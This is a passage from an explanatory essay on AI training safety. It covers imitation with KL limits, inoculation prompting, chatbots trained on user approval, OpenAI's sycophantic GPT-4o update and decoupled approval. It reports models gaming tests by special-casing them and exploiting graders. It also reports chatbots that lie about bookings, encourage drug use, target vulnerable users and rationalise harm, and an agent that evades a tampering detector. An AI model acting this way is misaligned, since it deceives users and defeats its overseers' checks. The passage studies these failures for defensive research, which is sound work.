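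With such a small α, the imitator may ask very often. Over an infinite lifetime, the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking is finite, so requests eventually become rare, though not necessarily soon. One bound in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* limits the total squared gap between the demonstrator's probabilities and the imitator's, and it grows as 1/α³. With the numbers above, the bound is about 2.4 × 10¹⁶, while a single step can contribute at most 1. An imitator that asked at every step of a robot's working life would satisfy this bound, although a real one might do far better.

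### With nobody to ask

With a fixed dataset, the imitator can work out when it should ask the demonstrator, but the demonstrator isn't there to answer. The requests also never become rarer, because only the demonstrator's answers would settle the disagreements between the models. In snow, the offline robot's models would disagree as much on the hundredth delivery as on the first.

Rescaling the probabilities so that they add up to one again would loosen the limit on how far the learner can diverge from the operators. In the red-light example, the probability of driving on would rise from 0.1 to 0.125, which is higher than the operators' true probability if the first model is correct. Each rescaling of this size lets the learner diverge from the operators by an extra 0.22 nats. If the same happened at all 200 decisions in a delivery, the limit would be loose by about 45 nats.

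The alternative is to let the agent refuse to act. Cohen and colleagues allow the learner's probabilities to add up to less than one. They suggest scoring an interrupted sequence as zero, which encourages the learner to act whenever its KL limit permits. A refusal must then end the episode, because a teaching chatbot that could leave one reply blank and continue would keep earning 0.5 for the student's silence.

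Refusing is also safe only if there is a safe way to stop. A chatbot can end a conversation, but stopping is dangerous for a robot halfway across a road. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that has no mentor but can always abstain for a reward of 0. Acting earns at most 1 and can lose any amount. When every situation is far from anything familiar, the agent has no safe way to discover where acting would earn a positive reward, and Plaut proves that its average shortfall then need not shrink with experience. An offline agent can avoid some harm by refusing, but it can't learn whether the refusal was necessary.

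### How far the result reaches

The theorem assumes an ideal imitator that no computer can run exactly. Cohen and colleagues expect real systems to show the same weakness as they become more careful and open-minded predictors, but this is an extrapolation. The theorem proves that a high-scoring policy with a small regularisation penalty exists, but not that training would find it.

Learning from stored judgements raises a further difficulty, because the program that computes the reward may be long. The program is short if the agent receives its reward as an observation and only has to add it up. But a reward model fitted to human judgements may have millions of parameters, and describing it could take so many bits that the theorem would no longer show an ordinary KL limit to be too loose. The teacher's silence suggests that simple behaviour can score well even under a learned classifier.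 However, Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that silence was simple for reasons other than its being optimal, so the experiment did not confirm that part of the theory.

The experiment used one language model, Mixtral, which is now old. The teacher's policy network was very small, with a single trainable layer that read Mixtral's internal activations. Such a network may be better at learning a simple habit than a subtle teaching strategy, regardless of what the imitator allows. The objective may also favour narrow behaviour. According to *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, 2026), KL-regularised training reduces diversity by construction, whichever algorithm is used.

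The automated judge, GPT-3.5-turbo, is a smaller problem. It is weak at judging teaching, but preferring a teacher who speaks to one who doesn't takes little skill. Its verdicts show that the trained teachers were worse than plain Mixtral, but they don't show how much of the decline came from Mixtral's errors as an imitator.

The teacher was trained online, writing new transcripts and receiving a score for each over 6 million steps. An offline learner has fewer chances to discover that silence is rewarded. But its reference policy may be trained on a few dozen demonstrations rather than a huge collection of text, and the imitator would then more often face unfamiliar situations where it has to guess.

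The paper's abstract describes all leading language models as KL-regularised to a purely predictive model. This is out of date, since some recent projects have dropped the KL term. Lambert also notes, in *Lecture 10* of a course on training language models, that the best practices for regularisation differ when the reward is verifiable.

### Replies and attempts at a usable version

The paper passed peer review and appeared at a conference in July 2025, but there seems to be no published replication of the experiment. One reader of a forum post by Cohen, Hutter and colleagues objected to the underlying argument, saying that anyone who can extrapolate the reward to a new situation can probably extrapolate normal behaviour too, so imitation need not be the weaker guide. Another answered that rewards extrapolate further, since one can recognise a cure for malaria as good even if finding it took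 steps that no demonstrator would have thought of. If rewards do extrapolate further, a reference policy that becomes stricter in new situations will also block some of the most useful behaviour. Cohen and colleagues accept this drawback in their own remedy, which they expect to limit superhuman performance.

In a further reply, the reader compared the silent teacher to adversarial examples, images altered so slightly that people see no change but a classifier gives the wrong answer. The reader suggested measuring divergence at several scales, from single tokens to a summary of the whole conversation. A summary such as "the teacher said nothing" might look strange even when each token looks likely. Nobody in the discussion tested this.

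A later paper, *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026), describes an agent that maximises reward most of the time but gives control to a trusted mentor when a situation looks risky. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent starts out believing that rewards as low as −L are possible. After long experience of good rewards, it has little to gain and a lot to lose from trying something new. The mentor takes over when the agent's expected value falls to −1. A probability of 2/(L+1) that every later reward will be −L is enough to trigger this, which is 0.2% for L = 999.

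Ebtekar and Cohen prove that with a large enough L, the agent will not be the first to cause any event that a short program can recognise. Each extra bit in that program doubles the L required. Like the earlier imitator, the agent is not computable, and it depends on mentors who can take control while it runs. It also avoids harmless novelties, such as a level of performance that no mentor can reach.

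Developers can already run a related method that needs no mentor. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a program that combines several models, some of which may be unsafe. The program draws a response from a randomly chosen model and accepts it with a probability that depends on how likely the other models were to write it. If it accepts nothing in R attempts, it abstains. In the strictest version with two models, if one model gives a response a probability of 0.5 and the other gives it 0.001, each attempt outputs that response with the lower probability, 0.001. The risk of an unsafe response is at most R times the safest model's risk or, in less strict versions, R times the average risk of the safest few models.

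With several imitators of the same people, the strictest version would take the same minimum as the pessimistic imitator, but over a handful of models instead of all the plausible ones. Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless language models may overlap very little, in which case the method would often abstain. Too much agreement is a more serious problem here, because imitators trained on the same data may share the same mistake. For example, ten models like Mixtral might all predict that a teacher who has been silent for several turns will stay silent. Cohen and colleagues call an ensemble a possible step in the right direction, but where catastrophe is possible, they hesitate to endorse one without a strong argument that it covers all the relevant possibilities.

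## Demonstrations that already exploit a grader

The silent teacher's reference policy may have been wrong because Mixtral had little relevant text to learn from. More data would not help if the demonstrators exploit the grader, like the delivery operators who drop parcels and then nudge them upright for the photograph. Suppose a clone of these operators drops 90% of its parcels, and the company corrects the reward so that careful handling scores one point more than dropping. With a KL penalty of weight λ = 1, the best policy still drops 77% of them, because the penalty now limits the correction. As with biased data in offline reinforcement learning, the dataset is at fault. Some researchers have therefore tried changing the context in which a model learns from the data, without adding a distance penalty.

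### Imitating answers that fool a grader

*School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor and colleagues, 2025) includes a dataset of harmless tasks whose recorded answers exploit a grader. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on these answers by imitation alone, so no grader ever rewarded the model. The model still exploited tests in unfamiliar coding problems by writing code that worked only for the listed test cases.

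The model also gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions that had nothing to do with grading. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when a narrow bad habit spreads into general misbehaviour. Tan and colleagues measured it with eight questions and 100 answers to each, and counted an answer as misaligned if a judge model scored it below 50 out of 100 for alignment. The effect was weaker in GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen2.5-32B.

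Fine-tuning on a control dataset of very similar examples without exploits did not cause emergent misalignment, so the exploits were responsible, not fine-tuning itself. Tan and colleagues also produced some emergent misalignment by training on harmless examples of unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos.

### Honest answers with the wrong reasoning

In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) describe a case where deleting the exploiting answers was not enough. They gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems with several test cases, one of which was wrong, so a program could pass them all only by treating the wrong case specially. In a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's request), they told the model to pass the tests even if it had to do this. The model special-cased a test in 28% of its answers.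 They then sampled ten answers per problem, selected honest ones and filtered out any remaining exploits, which left 146 training examples.

"Perfect labels" refers only to the final code. A judge model checked that the code did not special-case a test, and the researchers inspected the examples by hand. Nobody filtered the reasoning that the model wrote before the code. In one example, the model noticed that a test gave 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0. It considered adding a condition to satisfy the test, then wrote a correct function. The label was right, but a model trained on this example would still learn from the reasoning. The model mentioned the tests in half of the reasoning passages, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and pointed out that one was wrong in 20%.

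Before fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini on these examples, the researchers removed the instruction to pass the tests. On new problems of the same kind, the model then special-cased tests significantly more often than it had before training. When they left the instruction in, the rate fell.

Their explanation is that training reinforced the reasoning as well as the answer. With x for the problem and z for a line of reasoning, the chance of an exploit is

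$$P(\text{exploit}\mid x)=\sum_z \pi(z\mid x)\,\pi(\text{exploit}\mid x,z)$$

Training on honest answers makes a given line of reasoning less likely to end in an exploit, but if the demonstrations include test-focused reasoning, training can also make the model reason more often in ways that tend to lead to exploits. Suppose the model dwells on the tests in 20% of problems, and exploits them in half of those cases and in 2% of the others, for an overall exploit rate of 11.6%. If training raises the 20% to 50% but lowers the two exploit rates to 35% and 1%, the overall rate rises to 18%. If the model had instead started by dwelling on the tests in 80% of problems, with the same initial exploit rates, training it to the same endpoint would lower the overall rate from 40.4% to 18%.

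Other models fit this pattern. The same examples increased exploitation in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which often exploited the tests to start with. In every model, removing the instruction led to more exploitation than keeping it. The transfer between models also counts against a rival explanation, subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated output. The researchers expected a purely subliminal effect not to carry over to a different model, though subliminal learning may have added to the effect in GPT-4o-mini.

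Azarbal and colleagues also report that honest examples without the instruction led to nearly as much exploitation as standard training on exploits alone. A commenter objected that the standard run had kept the instruction to pass the tests. Such an instruction probably reduces how much exploitation a model learns, for the same reasons that inoculation prompting does, so the comparison is less striking than it seems.

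Another reader suspected that filtering had removed the problems where exploits come naturally, leaving those where the model could only talk about an exploit. Azarbal replied that ten samples often included an honest answer even for problems with a high exploit rate. This is plausible, since if the model exploits a problem 90% of the time, ten samples will include an honest answer 65% of the time. She also responded to the suggestion that the judge had missed some exploits, saying that she had found two or three by hand and removed them. The effect had also appeared earlier in a multiple-choice version, which needed no judge. The most direct test would be to train on the code without the reasoning. Azarbal agreed that this would be valuable, but the post does not include it.

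### Asking for the exploit during training

Removing an instruction that encouraged exploits made honest data harmful. Inoculation prompting does the reverse, adding such an instruction to data that contain exploits and omitting it when the model is in use. Tan and colleagues and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) proposed it at the same time, in separate papers that share the main title *Inoculation Prompting*.

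Wichers and colleagues took simple Python problems and replaced the correct answers with code that returned the value expected by the visible test. Suppose a problem asks for a function that counts the vowels in a word, and the visible test checks that it returns 3 for "banana". The recorded answer is a function that returns 3 for any word. In ordinary fine-tuning, the prompt contains the problem, the test and a request for a Python function, so the model learns to respond to such requests this way. The inoculated prompt adds a sentence saying that the code should pass the given test and "fail on all other inputs". The recorded answer stays the same, but it is now what the prompt asked for. In use, the model receives the prompt without the added sentence.

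Tan and colleagues suggest that this works because the prompt makes the recorded answer less surprising. If the model gives the fake function a probability of 0.01, behavioural cloning assigns it a loss of 4.61. If the added sentence raises the probability to 0.7, the loss is only 0.36, and training has less reason to change the model's general habits. Wichers and colleagues express a similar idea as an equation, which in simpler notation is

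$$T_{\text{after}}-T_{\text{before}}=k\,(T_{\text{data}}-T_{\text{prompted}})$$

T is the strength of a trait, here the exploit rate. The left side is the change in T under the ordinary prompt. The right side depends on the gap between T in the data and T in the untrained model when the inoculation prompt asks for exploits. The constant k measures how fully a change learned under one prompt carries over to the other. Suppose every recorded answer is an exploit, the untrained model exploits 5% of the time by default and 70% when asked, and k is 1. Training with the inoculation prompt then raises the default rate to 35%, whereas ordinary training would raise it to 100%.

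This predicts that prompts which bring out more of the bad behaviour before training protect better. Wichers and colleagues found correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in four of their five tests. The fifth is a serious counterexample, because the inoculation prompts protected Qwen 2 7B even though none of them made it exploit a test before training. The model had probably not yet learned to follow instructions. If k were close to 1, as it was in a separate test with GPT-4.1 mini, the equation would predict no protection.

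A simpler possibility is that the model ties what it learns to its training prompt, regardless of what the prompt means. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites work by Riché and Warncke that attributes part of the effect to this. This can't be the whole explanation, because instructions unrelated to exploits, such as a ban on writing C#, worked much worse on the same Qwen model.

An experiment by Tan and colleagues shows that the effect of a system prompt during training can depend on associations the model learned earlier. They taught a small model that "Alice" speaks German and "Bob" speaks Spanish, then trained it further on German answers alone. When the system prompt for this further training was "You are Alice", the model still spoke Spanish as Bob. With an ordinary assistant prompt, it began speaking German as Bob too. If they skipped the initial training on the two names,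 the Alice prompt did not keep the model from speaking German as Bob.

This makes the method hard to transfer to the delivery robot. The company could add a flag to every log entry meaning "the reviewer sees only a photograph", but the flag would have no meaning for a network trained from scratch. The log would also contain no examples of driving without the flag.

### Results and side effects

On coding problems, inoculation limited the harm from bad training data. When every training answer was an exploit, two of the four inoculation prompts even left Qwen 2 solving more problems correctly than before training. Wichers and colleagues think the model still learned Python syntax and instruction-following from the fake solutions. All four prompts also worked better than ordinary fine-tuning followed by a request for a general solution at test time.

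Tan and colleagues used a broader prompt, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", on Taylor and colleagues' dataset. It greatly reduced emergent misalignment, and the model hard-coded answers to unfamiliar coding problems much less often. But on tasks like those in the dataset, the model still exploited the grader even without the prompt. Tan and colleagues suggest this is because the prompt described general malice rather than exploiting the grader. It is hard to check how they measured this exploitation, because the judging instructions in their appendix are about security holes in code, apparently through a copying mistake.

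A developer therefore has to describe the behaviour that should not carry over, though knowing which examples contain it may matter less. In another experiment, Tan and colleagues mixed 6,000 examples of insecure code with 6,000 of secure code, and put a secret trigger phrase in the prompts of the insecure ones. Ordinary training produced a model that was misaligned whenever the trigger appeared. An inoculation prompt describing an assistant that turns evil when it sees "an unusual token" largely prevented this, although it did not specify the trigger or identify the affected examples.

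Small changes in wording can greatly alter how well an inoculation prompt works. In a test on flattery, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" was effective, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less so. Preliminary results from Wichers and colleagues also suggest that protection weakens as training continues, which would be a problem for large datasets.

Inoculation can suppress good traits along with bad ones. In one test, the training answers were empathetic and playful, and Wichers and colleagues inoculated against playfulness. The model did not become more playful, but it did not learn empathy either, probably because a request for a playful answer already brings out some empathy. When the traits were playfulness and brevity, and the inoculation was against brevity, the model still learned almost all the playfulness.

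After inoculated training, some models were also more willing to misbehave on request. Qwen 2.5 7B exploited tests when asked to and complied with harmful requests more often than it did after ordinary training on the same data. Wichers and colleagues found that two of the six models they tested complied more often with requests for the unwanted behaviour. They suggest adding examples of refusals to the training data.

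### Changing the prompt between writing and training

With a fixed dataset, the developer can change only the prompt that accompanies each stored answer. If the model is still writing answers during training, the developer can generate each one under an ordinary prompt, then train on it as if it had been written under a prompt that encouraged the exploit. Azarbal and another group of colleagues proposed this method, called recontextualisation, in October 2025. Tan and colleagues report that it can reduce the exploitation of flawed rewards. Swapping prompts did harm in the perfect-labels experiment because the change went the other way, from a prompt that encouraged exploits to one that did not.

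A related method, *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), labels the grading instead of the behaviour. It adds a description of the evaluation to each training prompt so that the model learns how its behaviour should vary with the evaluation. The aim is for the model to behave well under stricter evaluation than it received in training. Inoculation tries to stop flawed feedback from affecting behaviour in deployment, whereas this method tries to keep whatever is useful in the feedback. The evidence so far is two deliberately small experiments.

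### Artificial data and newer models

These datasets are artificial. Wichers and colleagues generated their exploits with a program that copied the expected output, and in the main test every training answer was an exploit. They also tested a half-and-half mixture, and Qwen 2 solved more problems after training with any of the inoculation prompts than it had before training. Because real datasets may contain mostly good behaviour, they also tried inoculation on clean data. It caused no significant loss on the tasks themselves, but one model followed general instructions less well after training on clean forum replies. Azarbal and colleagues accept that this objection applies to their own work. They confirmed their result only in one coding task and its multiple-choice variant, and they write that the mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models exploit rewards today.

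The two 2025 papers on inoculation tested it only with imitation. Tests from 2026 cover models that learn exploits through reinforcement learning, with mixed results. According to *Countdown-Code* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B exploited a loophole nearly 100% of the time when the prompt contained the training instruction, and almost never without it. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports that on coding tasks, inoculated models still exploited the tests in 23% to 45% of answers, depending on the system prompt. Without any remedy, the rate reached 49.8% under a system prompt that matched training. The margins of error are as large as 17 points, and the paper favours its own competing method, but the protection it reports is still much weaker than in *Countdown-Code*.

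Inoculation may work better against the spread of misbehaviour than against the exploit itself. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), models that learned to exploit rewards became more misaligned in general, but those trained with prompts presenting the exploits as acceptable scored about the same as models that never learned to exploit. A model trained beforehand on synthetic documents meant to instil the belief that the exploits were acceptable expressed that belief even under adversarial questioning, but still became misaligned after learning to exploit rewards.

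Low scores under ordinary prompts can also hide what a model has learned. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code with Tan and colleagues' "malicious, evil" prompt, and found misaligned answers under several other system prompts. One was a harmless request to reflect the tone and language of a post. Tan and colleagues had found something similar with a prompt about writing code, but their paper quotes that prompt as both "You write insecure code" and "You write secure code". The second version would be far more worrying, since a user might well include it to make the model safer.

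Despite these weaknesses, Anthropic has used the technique in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, according to the company's risk reports cited in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*. The paper also describes a variant that adds a password to the inoculation prompt, so that the developer can block the password once the model is in use. This helps only if the model ties the bad behaviour to the password and not to ordinary phrases in the rest of the prompt.

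## Chatbots trained on their users' approval

A company with a popular chatbot can repeatedly collect users' ratings of the chatbot's replies, train a new version on them and release that version. The chatbot can then influence the users who rate it, which a fixed dataset prevents. Williams, Carroll and colleagues simulated this cycle in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). Within a few rounds, their chatbots learned to lie about bookings and encourage drug use, because simulated users gave such replies better ratings.

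### Four kinds of conversation

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model whose safety training made it behave well in nearly all of these conversations. Language models also played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. About 130,000 different openings covered four kinds of conversation:

| Conversation | What earned good ratings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
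| Therapy | Support for a habit the user wants to indulge | To encourage drug use, theft and violence |
| Booking | No mention of an error, although the booking tool always fails | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
| Advice | The user's good mood after trying something harmful | To leave out the risks, so that more users try it |
| Politics | Agreement with the user's views | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

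In the therapy and political conversations, the simulated users already want agreement, and the chatbot only has to provide it. Williams and colleagues therefore call the behaviour "feedback gaming" and reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes to a person.

The advice conversations come closer to influencing an evaluator. A user who is unsure whether to skip a medicine asks the chatbot, and its answer changes the probability that the user skips it. In the simulation, users who skip it enjoy the experience and tend to rate the next reply more highly. A conversation's score is the average rating of its replies, so the higher rating also reinforces the earlier encouragement to skip the medicine.

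Some of this is deliberately unrealistic. The booking tool never works, and harmful choices always turn out pleasantly. In the rating model's prompt, Williams and colleagues wrote that one group of users with a spending problem wanted the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend. They also told the booking chatbot that users would not learn of an error unless it mentioned one, although they forbade it to invent ticket details. The experiments therefore show what training does if some people reward harmful replies, but not how many real people do. For evidence from real evaluators, they cite a study by Wen and colleagues from the same year, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead people about factual and coding questions.

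### How the rounds add up

In each round, the current chatbot held thousands of conversations. A program marked the best-rated sixteenth as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, and discarded the rest. The researchers made one training pass over the marked conversations with KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from single replies marked good or bad instead of pairs. The chatbot wrote nothing new during that pass, so the training in each round was offline, on a stored batch. The updated chatbot then produced the next batch. The researchers repeated this until the ratings stopped rising, and the harmful behaviour grew more extreme over the rounds.

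They also tried a simpler method that imitates only the best-rated sixteenth of conversations, which gave similar results but more slowly and less reliably. Suppose a booking chatbot trained this way starts out falsely claiming success in one of every 5,000 failed bookings, and those conversations always land in the best-rated sixteenth. If each new version copies the selected conversations exactly, false claims rise from 0.02% to 0.3% after one round, 5% after two and 82% after three.

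In this example, each round works like a quantilizer with q = 1/16, so the new policy stays within 2.8 nats of the previous one. But after three rounds, a conversation can be up to 4,096 times as likely as it was at the start, and the divergence from the original chatbot can reach 8.3 nats. A limit on each round does little to limit the total change unless the developer also measures the distance from the starting point. KTO, like DPO, compares each reply's probability with its probability under a reference policy. If the developer makes the latest chatbot the new reference in every round, the reference moves with the policy.

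Refilling the dataset also changes what the ratings cover. The first batch comes entirely from the original, well-behaved chatbot and contains very few lies. By the third round, users are rating hundreds of lies, and training can select the most convincing ones.

### Targeting two users in a hundred

Not everyone in therapy would want encouragement to gamble, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population. The chatbot was given notes describing each user as either gullible or overdependent on it, or as independent. The gullible or overdependent users rated encouragement highly, while the independent ones preferred advice to stop. Even when only 2% of users were gullible or overdependent, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving appropriate advice to almost everyone else.

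An example shows why ratings favour this split. Suppose dependent users rate encouragement 9 and honest advice 3, while the others rate encouragement 2 and honest advice 8. If 2% of users are dependent, the average rating is 7.90 when everyone gets honest advice, 2.14 when everyone gets encouragement, and 8.02 when only the dependent users get encouragement and the rest get honest advice. Targeting raises the average by only 0.12 points over honest advice for everyone, so a company that watches average satisfaction would hardly notice it.

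If the chatbot could not tell users apart, honest advice would be the better choice in this example until at least half of them were dependent. The notes made it easy to tell them apart. In tests where half the users were susceptible, the chatbot also learned to use an arbitrary cue, encouraging users whose notes mentioned a fondness for red but not those who liked blue. When the openings were identical, it could still learn about users from the conversation itself, but it made more mistakes. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with the rest.

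*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, a forum post with the same title as the paper, argues that the number of susceptible users matters more than their share. This is plausible, since 2% of several thousand conversations is still dozens of examples per round. A service with millions of users would have many examples of even very rare vulnerabilities.

Scores on standard public benchmarks for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity often did not change, even when every user in training rewarded harmful replies. When only 2% of users did so, the scores were the same as the original model's. The benchmark questions contain no sign that the user is susceptible, so they do not prompt the chatbot to behave differently. A reader of the forum post suggested including each user's notes in the tests. One of the researchers replied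 that this would be affordable and would probably detect some of the harmful behaviour, but not all of it.

Reading the model's reasoning would not have been a reliable check either. When the researchers asked a trained therapy chatbot to reason privately before answering, it occasionally wrote about exploiting the user's weaknesses. Far more often, it argued that the harmful advice was in the user's interest. In one case, according to the user's notes, thousands of doctors were certain that methamphetamine would kill this person, and the chatbot reasoned that the doctors were wrong. Training had never included private reasoning, so the distortion came from training on the replies alone.

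These results all come from small models that are now old. The researchers found the same rise in harmful behaviour in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so it was not limited to Llama.

### Added safety data and a model judge

One remedy was to mix examples of safe behaviour into every round. Even when these made up 75% of the training data, they reduced harmful behaviour only slightly in some kinds of conversation and hardly at all in therapy. They did improve the chatbot's scores on the sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks, so a developer who relied on those scores would have concluded that the remedy had worked.

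For the other remedy, Williams and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as a judge to remove harmful conversations before training. They tried a general instruction, a long list of principles and a five-point scale of harm. They also tried using the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often helped, but no version was consistently best.

Filtering failed for different reasons in different conversations. In the booking task, the judge was told that users could not see errors and that hiding one counted as deception. The chatbot stopped claiming false success but learned to discourage users from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The judge often failed to flag this. Williams and colleagues consider this behaviour harder to detect than a false booking, which the traveller will eventually discover.

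In therapy, the judge recognised harmful replies well, so only mild ones remained in the training data. The chatbot still eventually became so extreme that the judge rejected almost every conversation it produced. The researchers attribute this to the chatbot extrapolating from the replies that passed, among which the slightly more indulgent ones had better ratings. A delivery company would face the same problem if it deleted every log of speeding but its ratings still rose with speed below the limit, because the robot could learn that faster is better and exceed the limit. A pessimistic algorithm like those Li and colleagues studied would assign a low value to speeds missing from the data, but KTO has no such mechanism.

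The same judge would be more useful for checking replies before users see them. It would block most of the harmful therapy and political replies, which it can detect, but would miss many of the subtler ones about bookings and advice.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had a similar problem with real users in April 2025. It released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 24 and 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

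OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that user ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers and so probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

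A small shift in the balance between signals can change behaviour abruptly. If flattery loses one point on the primary signal and gains two on user ratings, it raises the total score once ratings have more than a third of the weight. But OpenAI's account is an early assessment, and it reports no experiment that separates the effect of the ratings from that of the update's other changes, which included the use of memory and fresher data. The case is therefore weaker evidence about cause than the simulations are, but it is much stronger evidence that the problem occurs outside simulations.

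Before the release, the new version did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the new version. The user trial measured success partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the update had added to training, so it was poorly suited to revealing that the model had learned to please raters.

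OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on Sunday 27 April, then began restoring the previous version of the model on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It then added tests for sycophancy to its release process and promised to block releases over behaviour problems, even when user trials look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let volunteers try some updates early.

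In its first post on the matter, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. This could catch advice that users later regret. However, long-term satisfaction is still a form of approval, and a chatbot has more opportunities to influence it over months than in a single reply. Williams and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that manipulation would be worst over long periods, but their own attempts to train on conversations of up to ten turns were too unstable to test this.

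GPT-4o's sycophancy was broad enough for OpenAI to recognise within days. Behaviour aimed at 2% of users could have lasted much longer.

### Asking about an action the agent did not take

A developer can try to remove a policy's incentive to influence the evaluator, instead of penalising the policy for moving away from a reference. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) do this in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* by sampling two actions independently from the same policy. The agent carries out one, and the evaluator judges the other. Training uses the judgement to make the judged action more or less likely.

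Suppose the delivery robot is equally likely to leave a parcel quietly or to ask the customer for five stars. The customer's honest approval is 1 for leaving quietly and 0 for asking, but being asked makes the customer feel obliged and adds 5 points to their next rating. With ordinary feedback, asking scores 5 and leaving quietly scores 1, so training makes the robot ask. With decoupled approval, the company has the customer rate an action sampled separately from the one the robot took. Whichever action the customer rates, the robot has asked for stars half the time, which adds 2.5 points on average. Asking therefore scores 2.5 and leaving quietly scores 3.5, which preserves the honest difference of one point.

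In general, let k be the action judged, δ(s,k) the honest approval and c the amount that the agent's real action adds to it. The average update is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k)+c)\,\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big]+\mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big]$$

The last term splits into a product because the two actions are independent, and its final factor is zero because the policy's probabilities always sum to one. Training therefore moves the policy, on average, as if nobody had influenced the evaluator. This holds only if c is the same whichever action the evaluator judges, an assumption Uesato and colleagues consider too strong for many real settings. A robot that says "asking for stars is polite" would violate it, because the remark raises approval only of asking.

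The researchers tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The distance between two movable blocks stores the feedback, so the agent can raise its score by pushing the blocks. They counted an episode as tampered with if the stored feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10 points.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
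| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Imitation of stored actions, protected feedback | 8% | 14.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, protected feedback | 6% | 14.8 |

"Protected feedback" is feedback that the agent could not alter during training. Agents trained on it still disturbed the blocks in 6% to 8% of episodes, so decoupled approval reduced tampering to about the rate expected from accidents.

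Most of the improvement over ordinary reinforcement learning came from training on approval, before decoupling was added. As in FMR, an agent trained this way considers only the judgement of its current action, so it gains nothing by travelling to the blocks to push them later. It tampered only when the blocks lay on its route to the apples. Decoupling then cut tampering from 18% to 6%, and from 26% to 12% in a version that learned a value for each action. These figures average only two training runs, but the runs differed by less than three percentage points.

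The detector failed in much the same way as the judge in the booking task. It had caught every case of tampering by an agent trained without it. But an agent trained with the detector's penalty learned to move both blocks a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

The evaluator in these tests was a program that had access to the value of each action, and training took about 100 million steps. Human evaluators would be far slower and less accurate. They would also have to imagine the results of actions that nobody took, which is harder than judging results they have seen.

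### Freezing the data or decoupling the judgement

Freezing the dataset rules out influence on the labels without any assumption about how influence works, but the developer can no longer correct mistakes or get judgements on new behaviour. Decoupled approval allows feedback to continue as the policy changes and doesn't restrict how far the policy moves from the demonstrations. But the developer needs evaluators who can judge hypothetical actions accurately, and has to assume that any influence affects all those judgements equally.

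Neither method corrects for evaluators' existing preferences or for what they can't see. The therapy users who liked encouragement would still approve of it in a stored log or when asked separately. The booking users would approve of a false confirmation as long as they believed it. The advice conversations are the most promising case, because training on approval of each reply alone would no longer reward encouragement for the user's later good mood.

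Separating the two actions is also harder for a chatbot than for a robot. A customer can judge whether the robot should have asked for stars without being asked for them, but a person has to read a chatbot's reply to judge it. Reading a persuasive reply may change the person's judgement of that particular reply, and decoupled approval assumes that this kind of influence is absent. A company could ask paid reviewers, rather than the users concerned, to judge the replies. Williams and colleagues note that a chatbot usually has no information about such reviewers and so cannot target their individual weaknesses, although it can still learn what wins approval from reviewers in general.
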